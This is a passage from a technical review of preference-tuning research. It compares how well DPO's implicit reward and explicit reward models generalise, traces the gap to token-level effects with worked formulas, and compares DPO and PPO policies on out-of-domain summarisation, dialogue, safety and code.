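| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 81.1 | 78.8 | 62.6 | 64.6 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 70.7 | 72.3 | 63.2 | 68.1 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |

On their own datasets the two methods are nearly equal, averaging 76.7 percent for the implicit reward and 76.6 percent for the explicit model. On the other datasets the explicit model leads in every row. When Lin and colleagues compared individual runs, the explicit model won 52 percent of the comparisons in distribution and over 90 percent out of distribution. The implicit reward's out-of-distribution accuracy was 3 points lower on average and 7 points lower at most.

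Moving to a new dataset reduced both methods' accuracy by far more than the difference between the methods. Accuracy fell by about 10 points for the explicit reward models and about 13 for the implicit rewards, though noisier labels in some of the test sets may account for part of both drops.

The explicit model is more accurate on average, but not in every case. In a breakdown by test set for Gemma-2B, it leads in 11 of the 15 combinations of training set and unfamiliar test set. After training on HH-RLHF, the implicit reward was five points less accurate on Nectar, but after training on Arena, it was about one point more accurate on Nectar and UltraFeedback. A one-point lead means little, because the averages from this breakdown differ by about that much from the three-seed averages in the table.

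### Separating the two shifts

To study each shift separately, Lin and colleagues ran two further tests with Gemma-2B. For the response shift, they trained on UltraFeedback and tested on new responses to its validation prompts. The standard instruction-tuned Llama-3-8B and a version trained with several rounds of DPO wrote these responses, and GPT-4 labelled the new pairs by the same procedure as the original ones. For the prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles. The same group of labellers had compared the summaries in both datasets. The explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward under both shifts.

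The explicit models trained for one epoch (one pass through the data) at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, and the DPO policies for two epochs at $1 \times 10^{-6}$ with $\beta = 0.03$. Separate settings are fairer than using the same ones for both methods, but Lin and colleagues chose them by accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using only the Gemma models, and then applied them to every other combination. During this search, the accuracy of Gemma-7B's implicit reward ranged from 78.1 to 80.5 percent, a spread almost as wide as the average gap out of distribution. Tuning DPO for each dataset might therefore narrow the gap, unless the explicit model gained as much from the same tuning.

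Models with 2 to 7 billion parameters are also small by the standards of 2026, and it is unclear from these results whether the gap shrinks with scale. The gap was smaller for Gemma-7B (1 to 2 points) than for Gemma-2B (3 to 4.4 points), but it reached 4.9 points for Mistral-7B, which is about the same size as Gemma-7B.

### DPO models on reward-model benchmarks

Public benchmarks include larger models but offer less control. RewardBench has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four sections: ordinary chat, chat with trick questions, safety, and reasoning about mathematics and code. A fifth section, Prior Sets, combines test data from older preference datasets and counts half as much as each of the others. Lambert and colleagues evaluated more than 80 models, including many DPO models released as chatbots.

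Explicit reward models trained as classifiers took the first seven places among the open models, with scores between 78.7 and 89.0. The best DPO model, StableLM 2 12B Chat, scored 77.4. The Tülu 2 DPO models improved with size, from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but the largest still scored below several classifiers a tenth of its size. The Qwen 1.5 chat models did not improve steadily with size.

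The difference was greatest on the Prior Sets. DPO models in the top 20 scored between 48 and 56 percent there, close to guessing, while the classifiers scored between 71 and 75. Some classifiers had an advantage because they were trained on the training portions of the same datasets. The Starling classifiers were not, and the 34-billion-parameter version still reached 71.4 percent. But some DPO models did well on trick questions. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 70.2 percent, compared with 57.2 for the same Starling model.

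These rankings cannot isolate the effect of DPO, because the models differ in their training data and often in their base model. Lin and colleagues ran a matched comparison on RewardBench with Gemma-2B. The explicit reward model scored higher than DPO's implicit reward after training on HH-RLHF (68.5 versus 61.6 percent) and UltraFeedback (69.4 versus 63.8), but lower after training on Arena (56.3 versus 60.1).

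The implicit reward also depends on having the right reference policy. When Lambert and colleagues left it out and ranked responses by each DPO model's probabilities alone, 14 models lost between 4.5 and 18 points of accuracy. Using a similar but incorrect reference model reduced accuracy almost to chance. This matters because some developers do not document which reference policy they used.

The successor benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), does not update the comparison, because its results cover classifiers and language models prompted to act as judges, but not implicit rewards. Its task is harder, since reward models must pick the one correct response out of four. The entries labelled "Tulu 8B DPO" are classifiers made by training a DPO model as an explicit reward model. The best of them scored 68.7 percent, and the best classifier that started from the same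 model before DPO scored 68.2 percent. DPO models thus seem to be a reasonable starting point for explicit reward models, whatever the quality of their implicit rewards.

On *RMGAP* (2026), a newer benchmark that tests reward models on diverse preferences, the implicit reward of Tülu 3 8B DPO ranked 55.4 percent of pairs correctly. Two classifiers from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, reached 70.0 and 68.0 percent. Tülu 3 8B is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, so model size does not explain its low score. The Skywork models learned from different preference pairs, which may explain the gap.

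### A contrary result with 13-billion-parameter models

One matched comparison, in *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), favoured DPO. The benchmark focuses on subtle errors, and in most cases GPT-4o wrote both the chosen and the rejected response. For chat prompts, the rejected response contains an inserted factual error. For mathematics and code, it is a failed attempt at the same problem. Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting. This lets the benchmark pair a short correct answer with a detailed, formatted wrong one.

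Liu and colleagues tested models from the Tülu 2.5 series that shared their preference data, with these accuracies in percent:

| Training data | Implicit reward | Explicit reward model | DPO policy without the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 60.1 | 54.4 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 56.9 | 53.6 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 54.1 | 44.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 52.2 | 47.8 |

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the implicit reward leads by 2 to 5 points, about as much as it trails in those of Lin and colleagues. Liu and colleagues attribute the lead to the reference policy, since accuracy drops sharply without it. But Lin and colleagues also used the reference policy, so it cannot explain why the two studies disagree.

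The type of shift may explain more, since two of RM-Bench's four domains are mathematics and code, while Lin and colleagues' main tests used chat, question answering and summaries. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) repeated the matched comparison with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit reward was less accurate on paraphrased or translated responses, but comparable or better when the subject changed, for instance from chat to mathematics. The RewardBench results for Gemma-2B fit this explanation only in part. On the reasoning section, the implicit reward led 73.6 to 62.0 percent after training on Arena but trailed 71.7 to 83.0 percent after training on UltraFeedback. The RM-Bench comparison also has only one pair of models per dataset, and most of the scores are not far above guessing.

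In matched experiments on models of up to about 8 billion parameters, the implicit reward is usually a few points less accurate than an explicit reward model on unfamiliar chat and summarisation data, but it can match or beat the explicit model when the task itself changes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes a broader claim than these results support, stating that DPO's simplification "comes at the cost of generalization". The matched comparisons end at 13 billion parameters, so the size of the gap in much larger models is uncertain.

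### Ranking responses and writing them

Ranking accuracy does not measure the quality of the text the policy writes. The implicit reward can rank a pair correctly while the policy still writes the worse response more often, as in Yang and colleagues' example, and a ranking error between two responses that the policy almost never produces has little effect on what users see.

Even for explicit reward models, accuracy does not reliably predict how well the trained policy will perform. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models whose accuracy they had measured on RewardBench 2, then tested the resulting policies on nine other tasks. Twelve of the reward models came from the same model family as the policy and had learned from similar prompts. Three of these twelve were trained on flipped preferences. Their accuracies were only 6 to 42 percent, and their policies averaged between 38.0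 and 56.4. Among the other nine, accuracy ranged from about 50 to 69 percent, yet the policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7. A reward model from outside that family, built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had a higher accuracy of 72.9 percent, but its policy scored only 54.5, barely above the 54.1 it had before training. Accuracy was much more informative when the reward model only had to select the best of 16 finished responses, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation, among the top reward models, between the original RewardBench score and performance after RLHF.

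A DPO policy can also perform well when its implicit reward ranks some responses poorly. Tülu 3 8B DPO averaged 60.3 on the nine tasks, level with the better PPO policies, although its implicit reward did little better than guessing on *RMGAP*. The two results come from different prompts, so they do not contradict each other. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues likewise found only a weak link between a DPO policy's implicit-reward accuracy and its win rate. Ranking accuracy matters more directly when developers use the implicit reward to label new pairs. Lin and colleagues obtained better policies when they used the explicit reward model for this labelling.

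## Why the implicit reward follows surface wording

The accuracy gap between implicit and explicit rewards is puzzling because the two kinds of reward model are nearly identical. Both can start from the same language model, learn from the same preference pairs and minimise the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute a score from the network, and Razin and colleagues traced much of the gap to this difference. An explicit reward model scores the network's internal summary of the whole response. The implicit reward depends on the probabilities of the response's specific tokens, so training on one wording can leave the score of another wording unchanged, or even lower it.

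### Two ways to read a score from one network

A language model's main network condenses the text so far into a vector of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden representation. The output layer, or unembedding matrix, contains one vector of the same length for each token in the vocabulary. A token is more likely to come next if its vector has a larger inner product with the hidden representation, which is large when the two point in similar directions.

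An explicit reward model replaces the unembedding matrix with a single trainable vector $u$. If $h(x,y)$ is the hidden representation after the network has read the prompt and the whole response, the two rewards are

$$r(x,y) = \langle u, h(x,y)\rangle, \qquad \hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}$$

where $y_k$ is the response's token number $k$ and $y_{<k}$ stands for the tokens before it.

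Hidden representations capture much of a text's meaning, so two wordings of the same answer usually have similar representations. The explicit reward multiplies both representations by the same vector $u$, so the two wordings get similar scores. The implicit reward uses a different row of the unembedding matrix for each word, and changes to one row during training may not carry over to another.

### What one training step does to other responses

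Razin and colleagues calculated how a single gradient step on one preference pair changes the reward of some other response $y'$. To keep the result readable, they held the hidden representations fixed, so that training adjusts only $u$ or the unembedding matrix. With $h(y')$ as shorthand for the representation of $y'$ together with its prompt, the explicit reward changes by

$$\Delta r(y') = \eta\, g\,\big(\langle h(y'), h(y_w)\rangle - \langle h(y'), h(y_l)\rangle\big)$$

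Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $g = \sigma(r(y_l) - r(y_w))$ is the same kind of weight as in the DPO gradient. The reward of $y'$ rises if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's. The wording of $y'$ affects this change in reward only through its representation.

The implicit reward needs a calculation for every combination of a position in $y'$ and a position in a training response. Suppose that $y'$ has token $a$ at some position, where the model predicts the next-token distribution $p$, and that the training response has token $b$ at a position where the model predicts $q$. Raising the log-probability of a token moves its row of the unembedding matrix towards the hidden representation at that position, and moves every row away from it in proportion to the token's predicted probability. The effect of one such update on the other token is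 the similarity of the two hidden representations multiplied by a coefficient:

$$\rho = \mathbb{1}[a=b] - q(a) - p(b) + \sum_v p(v)\,q(v)$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[a=b]$ equals 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Adding up all combinations of positions $k$ and $j$ gives the total change, apart from terms of order $\eta^2$:

$$\Delta \hat r(y') \approx \eta\, g\,\beta^2 \Big(\sum_{k,j} \rho^{w}_{k,j}\,\langle h_k(y'), h_j(y_w)\rangle - \sum_{k,j} \rho^{l}_{k,j}\,\langle h_k(y'), h_j(y_l)\rangle\Big)$$

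Here $h_k$ is the representation just before token $k$, and the superscripts on $\rho$ show whether the comparison is with the chosen or the rejected response.

If the tokens match, $\rho$ is never negative, and similarity to the chosen response raises the reward, as it does in the explicit model. If they differ, $\rho$ can be negative, in which case similarity to the chosen response lowers the reward. This tends to happen when each token would be a likely continuation in the other's place, as is typical of synonyms.

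### One synonym, worked through

Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with a statement. The chosen response is "yes" and the rejected one is "no". The model currently gives "yes" a probability of 0.4, "no" 0.3, "sure" 0.2 and "nope" 0.1, so the sum at the end of the coefficient is $0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.3$. All four words follow the same prompt, so the representations before them are identical, and we can set their inner product to 1.

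For "sure", the coefficient with "yes" is $0 - 0.2 - 0.4 + 0.3 = -0.3$, and the coefficient with "no" is $0 - 0.2 - 0.3 + 0.3 = -0.2$. The change in its implicit reward is the difference, $-0.1$, in units of $\eta g \beta^2$. For the explicit reward, suppose that the representations after reading each word have an inner product of 1 with themselves, 0.9 with a synonym and 0.2 with a word of opposite meaning. The changes are then as follows:

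| Response | $\rho$ with "yes" | $\rho$ with "no" | Change in implicit reward | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes (chosen) | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 | +0.8 |
| sure | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.1 | +0.7 |
| nope | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| no (rejected) | −0.4 | 0.7 | −1.1 | −0.8 |

The explicit reward has learned something about "sure" and "nope" from a pair that contains neither. The probabilities of all words must sum to one, and "yes" has gained more probability than "no" has lost, so the implicit reward of "sure" has fallen even though it means the same as the chosen response. The implicit reward of "nope" has fallen by the same amount, so the training step doesn't show whether "sure" or "nope" is better.

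### A proof for unseen tokens

Theorem 2 of Razin and colleagues generalises this example. It rests on these assumptions:

- The hidden representations stay fixed during training.
- Every response in the training data is one token long.
- Both reward models are capable of ordering every training pair correctly.
- The learning rate is small enough for gradient descent to converge.

The test pairs also consist of one-token responses, none of which appears in the training data. Under these conditions, both reward models end up ordering all the training pairs correctly. On the test pairs, however, the implicit reward's accuracy stays at exactly 50 percent throughout training, no matter how informative the hidden representations are, because the two responses always tie and a tie counts as half. The explicit model eventually orders correctly every test pair that the max-margin separator orders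 correctly. This separator is the direction that divides the chosen from the rejected training responses by the widest margin.

With one-token responses, the chosen and rejected tokens follow the same prompt, so the gradient terms that involve the predicted probabilities cancel. Only the unembedding rows of tokens in the training pairs change. Two unseen tokens keep their original rows, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under the reference policy, and their implicit rewards remain equal.

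The failure occurs with new responses; new prompts alone do not cause it. Im and Li (2025) had proved that, under similar conditions, an implicit reward can generalise well to unseen prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

Ordinary preference data are less extreme than the data the theorem assumes. A few thousand long responses contain most common tokens, and a paraphrase usually shares some words with the text it replaces. Normal training also updates the main network, which adds terms to both formulas that depend on the architecture and are hard to interpret. The theorem therefore establishes a mechanism but not how large its effect is in practice. Razin and colleagues trained all the parameters in their experiments to see whether the effect persists.

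### Agreement and disagreement in other words

Their most controlled experiment used 80 training prompts and 40 test prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. The researchers wrote four chosen responses that express agreement, such as "In my view, the answer is yes", and four rejected ones that express disagreement, such as "My judgement: never". They trained both kinds of reward model from four language models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and tested the reward models on paraphrases such as "My response would be absolutely" and "I lean toward nope".

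With the original responses, both reward models ordered every pair correctly, even for new prompts. With the paraphrases, the explicit models still ordered 100 percent of pairs correctly, but the implicit rewards did so for only 2.2 percent on the training prompts and 1.9 percent on the new ones. Other learning rates, and values of $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.1, gave similar results.

An accuracy of 2 percent, far below chance, means that the implicit reward almost always ranked paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement, even though agreement won in every training pair. The one-token theorem cannot explain this, since it implies 50 percent, but the full update formula can. Suppose that we consider only the final word of each response and that its coefficient is $-0.3$ in every comparison. Suppose also that the representation after "My response would be", which opens the paraphrased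 agreement, has an inner product of 0.9 with those after the chosen responses' openings and 0.5 with those after the rejected ones' openings, and that "I lean toward", which opens the paraphrased disagreement, has the opposite pattern. A training step then changes the reward of the paraphrased agreement by $-0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = -0.12$ and that of the paraphrased disagreement by $+0.12$. With these invented numbers, the paraphrased agreement loses reward because its opening is more similar to those of the chosen responses.

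The experiment was designed to make the effect visible. The models were trained on the same eight sentences for 50 epochs, and the prompt never affected which answer was better. A 98-point gap between the reward models is unlikely with more varied data.

### Chat and mathematics data

To test the effect on such data, Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. One set of runs used 2,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, and another used 1,000 pairs from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. Both kinds of reward model ordered more than 99 percent of their training pairs correctly, so a difference on new data cannot be due to one kind fitting the training set less well.

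After UltraFeedback training, they tested two kinds of shift. For a token-level shift, GPT-4.1 reworded the held-out responses or translated them into French or Spanish. A manual check of 40 paraphrases found only one that changed the meaning. For a domain shift, the test pairs came from RewardMATH and from the mathematics and code parts of RewardBench. After RewardMATH training, the mathematics part of RewardBench served as the token-level shift, while the code part and all the UltraFeedback test sets served as the domain shift.

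The researchers also tested a generative reward model, which reads a prompt and response followed by the question whether the answer is correct, and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward. It is informative because it keeps the unembedding matrix, as the implicit reward does, but it always looks up the probability of the same token. The words of the response can affect its score only through the hidden representation. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over models, test sets and three random seeds:

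| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Generative | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 71.4 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Token-level shift | 66.5 | 66.6 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Domain shift | 62.1 | 61.6 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.9 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Token-level shift | 98.8 | 91.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Domain shift | 50.5 | 56.3 | 51.7 |

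The implicit reward is the least accurate of the three under both token-level shifts. The generative model behaves more like the explicit one, which supports the idea that the implicit reward is less accurate because it looks up the response's own tokens. The comparison is imperfect because the generative model uses a different loss function.

The UltraFeedback results fit the explanation less well than the averages suggest. If sensitivity to tokens fully explained the gap, the gap should widen as the wording moves further from the training data. The gap was 10.6 points on the held-out pairs and 10.8 on the paraphrased ones, but only 5.0 on the Spanish translations and 2.9 on the French ones, although a translation replaces nearly every word. Razin and colleagues argue that the held-out pairs are already close to a token-level shift, since they express familiar kinds of content in new words.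 That may explain the large gap on the held-out pairs, but not why translation narrows it. Part of the reason could be that the implicit reward started only about 15 points above guessing and had less accuracy to lose.

The 47-point gap on RewardBench mathematics is much more striking, because both reward models had reached 97 percent on held-out RewardMATH pairs. But according to Lambert and colleagues, the chosen solution in these RewardBench pairs is a human-written reference answer and the rejected one is a language model's faulty attempt. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising who wrote a solution, without checking the mathematics. The explicit models may have done some of this, since they were 98.8 percent accurate here and only 60.4 percent accurate on code. If so, they too relied on style, but on an aspect of it that carried over to the new test.

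The domain-shift result after UltraFeedback training, where the implicit reward led by about 10 points, also depends on the test set:

| Test set | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench mathematics | 51.3 | 73.7 |
| RewardBench code | 75.4 | 83.0 |
| RewardMATH | 59.4 | 59.3 |

The lead comes from RewardBench, mostly from its mathematics pairs, and disappears on the other mathematics dataset. After RewardMATH training, the implicit reward again did better on code, with 74.0 percent against 60.4 percent. On the four UltraFeedback test sets, both reward models scored between 43 and 49 percent, slightly worse than guessing. Their near-equal averages in the last row of the larger table therefore combine the implicit reward's clear lead on code with below-chance scores for both models on chat.

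The researchers also tested two other differences between the reward models, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The implicit reward uses the hidden representations throughout a response, while the explicit reward uses only the last one, so they trained an explicit model on the average of all of them. They also trained an implicit reward without a reference policy. Neither change altered the pattern, which rules out these differences as its cause. The second result does not contradict the large losses in accuracy that RewardBench and RM-Bench recorded without the reference policy, because they removed it from finished DPO models that had been trained with one.

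Explicit rewards are also sensitive to wording, as their drop from 75.2 to 66.5 percent shows. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found the same weakness in vision-language reward models, which score a robot's behaviour against a written goal. Many gave identical behaviour a different score when the goal was paraphrased, and neither larger models nor explicit reasoning removed the problem. The study paraphrased the instruction, not the response, but its result is still a reason not to rely on a separate reward model to judge meaning.

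### Does the implicit reward suffer from having to generate?

The accuracy gap might also arise because the implicit reward has to learn to generate correct solutions as well as recognise them. Raising the reward of a correct solution also makes the policy more likely to write it, and for many problems, finding a solution is harder than checking one. Lin and colleagues mention a conjecture of this kind. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* makes a separate claim, using the difference between generating and verifying to explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO.

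Razin and colleagues showed that a policy's implicit reward can rank responses accurately even if the policy almost never generates a correct one. In their proof, they multiply the reference probability of every correct response by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the incorrect ones alone and rescale the probabilities to sum to 1. The result is the optimal RLHF policy for a reward of $\delta$ for correct responses and zero for all others. The implicit reward of every correct response is then exactly $\delta$ higher than that of every incorrect one, so the ranking is perfect. But the probability of generating a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which is about 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.1$. If the reference policy solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the new policy solves it fewer than three times in a billion.

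The proof shows that such a policy exists, but not that training will find one. To test whether it does, the researchers used Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Anyone can check a proposed route by following it, but finding one in a large network is much harder unless P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. They trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 randomly generated networks of ten points, each with a valid route as the chosen response and an invalid one as the rejected response.

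On 200 new networks, the implicit reward identified the valid route in 99.3 percent of pairs and the explicit model in 98.0 percent. When the researchers had the DPO-trained policy write one route for each training and test network, none was valid. This shows that a policy can rank solutions almost perfectly while being practically unable to write them, although one attempt per network cannot rule out a small chance of success.

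The experiment also fits the token-level explanation. Every response is an arrangement of the same ten numbers, so the test responses contain no unfamiliar tokens that could distort the implicit reward. But the experiment does not refute the idea that DPO policies produce worse text because generation is hard. Razin and colleagues say that such gaps may still matter for the policies themselves.

### Reconciling the results with a more uniform deficit

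Lin and colleagues had found that the explicit reward model almost always did better on unfamiliar data, which seems to conflict with the implicit reward doing better under domain shift. Part of the disagreement arises because most of their tests changed the prompts and wording but kept a similar kind of task. These changes are more like the token-level shift than the move from chat to mathematics, so the token-level explanation also predicts that the implicit reward will do worse on those tests.

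The way the two responses in a test pair differ could also matter. Lambert and colleagues note that many of RewardBench's code pairs differ only by one or two tokens, where a bug was inserted. The log-ratios of all tokens before the bug are identical and cancel, so the difference in implicit reward comes entirely from the bug and the tokens after it. The explicit model has to detect the same small change in a single vector that summarises the whole program. Sensitivity to exact tokens could therefore help the implicit reward on these pairs, even though it is a weakness when a paraphrase changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

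This idea would also account for the implicit reward's lead on RM-Bench, where many of the rejected responses contain a small inserted error. Some of the public DPO models on RewardBench show a similar contrast. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat scored 90.4 percent on reasoning, higher than the 34-billion-parameter Starling classifier, but only 42.9 percent on the older preference test sets. The idea is still a hypothesis, and it does not explain the implicit reward's lead on RewardBench mathematics, where a human solution and a model's attempt differ throughout. The advantage also does not extend to reasoning prompts in general. On *RMGAP*, Tülu 3 8B DPO's implicit reward scored 54.1 percent on reasoning, its lowest result in four categories.

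The studies disagree about whether the implicit reward or the explicit reward model does better on RewardBench's reasoning tasks after UltraFeedback training. Lin and colleagues found the explicit model ahead by 11 points in their Gemma-2B test. Razin and colleagues found the implicit reward ahead, averaging about 78 percent on mathematics and code against about 63 percent for the explicit model. Between the two studies, the implicit rewards differ by only about 7 points and the explicit models by 20, so most of the disagreement comes from the explicit models.

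The amount of training data is a plausible cause. Lin and colleagues trained on the full UltraFeedback set, while Razin and colleagues used their small sample. An explicit model has to learn its vector $u$ from scratch, and 2,000 chat comparisons may be too few to find a direction that also separates good from bad mathematics. The explicit models reached 51.3 percent accuracy on RewardBench mathematics, hardly better than guessing, and this varied by about 4 points between random seeds.

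More data could help the implicit reward on familiar tasks too, by covering more ways to word an answer. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, it trailed by 10.6 points after training on the small sample, but by less than 2 points on average with the full set. If the extra data explains the smaller gap, results from small samples overstate the weakness of implicit rewards trained on hundreds of thousands of pairs, and the implicit reward's lead under domain shift may also disappear at that scale. But the base models, number of epochs and selection of test pairs also differed, and neither study varied only the number of training pairs.

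## How DPO and PPO policies perform on new prompts

Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to the text a policy generates, so testing generalisation also requires comparing generated responses. A direct test is to train policies on one kind of prompt and evaluate them on another. Most comparisons of DPO and PPO instead use held-out prompts from the training dataset or a set of general benchmarks, which measure overall quality but show less about generalisation.

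### From Reddit posts to news articles

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues took a DPO policy and a PPO policy that they had trained to summarise Reddit posts, and tested both on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Both policies started from the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared each summary with the dataset's reference summary, using the same instructions as for Reddit but with "forum post" changed to "news article". The table gives win rates at two sampling temperatures, which control how random the output is. At a temperature of 0, the model always writes the most probable next token.

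| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

At temperature 0, DPO's win rate on Reddit posts was about 61 percent and PPO's was 57 percent, a smaller lead for DPO than on news articles. PPO had also trained on additional Reddit posts without labels, which DPO could not use. Both win rates were at least 25 points lower on news articles, although part of the drop may be because the reference summaries of news articles are harder to beat.

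The test does not show that DPO generalises better. It covers one task and one pair of datasets, and the PPO policy was already weaker on Reddit, so its low score on news may reflect poor training. Good PPO models were hard to find at the time. For dialogue, the researchers tried a publicly available PPO model and found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model.

### The same shift with newer models

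Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, repeated the move from Reddit to news with Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. In a second test, policies learned from answers on a Reddit forum about engineering and then answered questions from one about cooking. The closest comparison comes from runs in which the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3-7B on example responses from both domains, then trained it on preference pairs from the original domain only. The table gives win rates in percent:

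| Test | Training | Original domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts to news articles | Fine-tuning only | 41.5 | 40.4 |
| | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 87.8 | 66.9 |
| | Fine-tuning, then PPO | 46.3 | 42.9 |
| Engineering to cooking | Fine-tuning only | 62.3 | 66.2 |
| | Fine-tuning, then DPO | 59.1 | 57.4 |
| | Fine-tuning, then PPO | 62.9 | 61.7 |

On summaries, DPO's win rate fell 21 points from Reddit to news, while PPO's fell only 3. But PPO had raised the win rate on Reddit by only 5 points, compared with 46 for DPO. In both cases a little over half of the improvement carried over to news, and DPO's news summaries were far better than PPO's. A small drop between domains can therefore reflect weak training rather than good generalisation.

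PPO did better than DPO on the cooking questions, reversing the ranking. Both methods did worse on them than the fine-tuned model had before preference training, DPO by 9 points and PPO by 4. PPO also did slightly better on the engineering questions.

With Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning again added little on news articles. Fine-tuning on both domains gave a win rate of 57.3 percent. PPO raised it to 58.1 percent, and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which replaces PPO's value function with a comparison among several sampled responses, raised it to 60.7 percent.

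The choice of fine-tuning examples could matter much more. Karouzos and colleagues also tested ORPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, its win rate on news was 35.3 percent after fine-tuning on Reddit alone and 57.0 percent when the examples included news. They also trained OLMo-3-7B with DPO on news pairs in which a larger model had written the chosen summary. This raised the win rate on news to 72.3 percent, but such training made the policies' outputs much less varied.

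### Dialogue, safety and code

The experiments in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* favour PPO more clearly, but their test prompts come from the same datasets as the training prompts, so they measure general quality. For dialogue, Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF. GPT-4 preferred the PPO policy's response in 42 percent of comparisons and the DPO policy's in 30 percent, and called the rest ties. Zeng and colleagues reproduce these figures in their October 2026 tutorial and conclude that reinforcement learning appears to be a necessary step in training language models. One comparison on a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023 is weak support for such a general conclusion.

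The safety experiments are more informative about why DPO falls behind. The SafeRLHF dataset labels each response as safe or unsafe and also records which of two responses is more helpful. Xu and colleagues preferred the more helpful response if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They began with a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a separate set of instructions, so the responses in the preference pairs were unlike the model's own. They then changed DPO's training in several steps:

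| Training | Safe responses | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after more fine-tuning, on SafeRLHF's safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| The same, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, one round | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, four rounds | 99.9% | −2.96 |
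| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |

The extra fine-tuning brought the reference policy closer to the preference data and raised the share of safe responses by 16 percentage points. Removing pairs whose responses had the same safety label raised that share further. However, the policy learned helpfulness from the pairs in which both responses were safe, and without them the helpfulness score fell sharply.

Iterative DPO instead addresses the mismatch by changing the training data. The fine-tuned model generates new responses, a learned reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the resulting pairs. The new policy then becomes the reference policy for the next round. After two rounds, the policy was as safe as the PPO policy but much less helpful. Iterative DPO uses both an explicit reward and fresh samples, so the difference in helpfulness probably has another cause.

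On programming problems, PPO's lead was larger. PPO raised the share of introductory problems in the APPS benchmark that Code Llama 34B solved within five attempts from 38.6 to 44.4 percent, while iterative DPO lowered it to 34.2 percent. On CodeContest, a harder benchmark, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2 percent of the test problems, PPO 22.4 percent and iterative DPO 3.2 percent. Ordinary DPO solved none, and many of the programs its policy wrote were meaningless fragments.

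These programming results are weak evidence on whether an explicit reward model generalises better than an implicit reward, because PPO's reward came from running each program on test cases, not from a learned reward model. Ordinary DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the CodeContest dataset rather than programs the model had written itself.

PPO's lead also depended on careful tuning. With batches of 64 responses, the basic version of PPO solved only 18.0 percent of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as the fine-tuned model it started from. Xu and colleagues then made three changes, one after another:

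- Normalising the advantages, PPO's estimates of how much better a response is than expected, raised the result to 38.1 percent.
- Much larger batches raised it to 42.3 percent.
- Letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained policy raised it to 44.4 percent.

Testing only the basic version of PPO would have made iterative DPO look much better than PPO. The same changes to PPO hardly mattered for dialogue, where basic PPO scored 0.706 on a separate reward model used only for evaluation, tuned PPO scored 0.718 and DPO scored 0.611.

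### Eleven benchmarks and identical data

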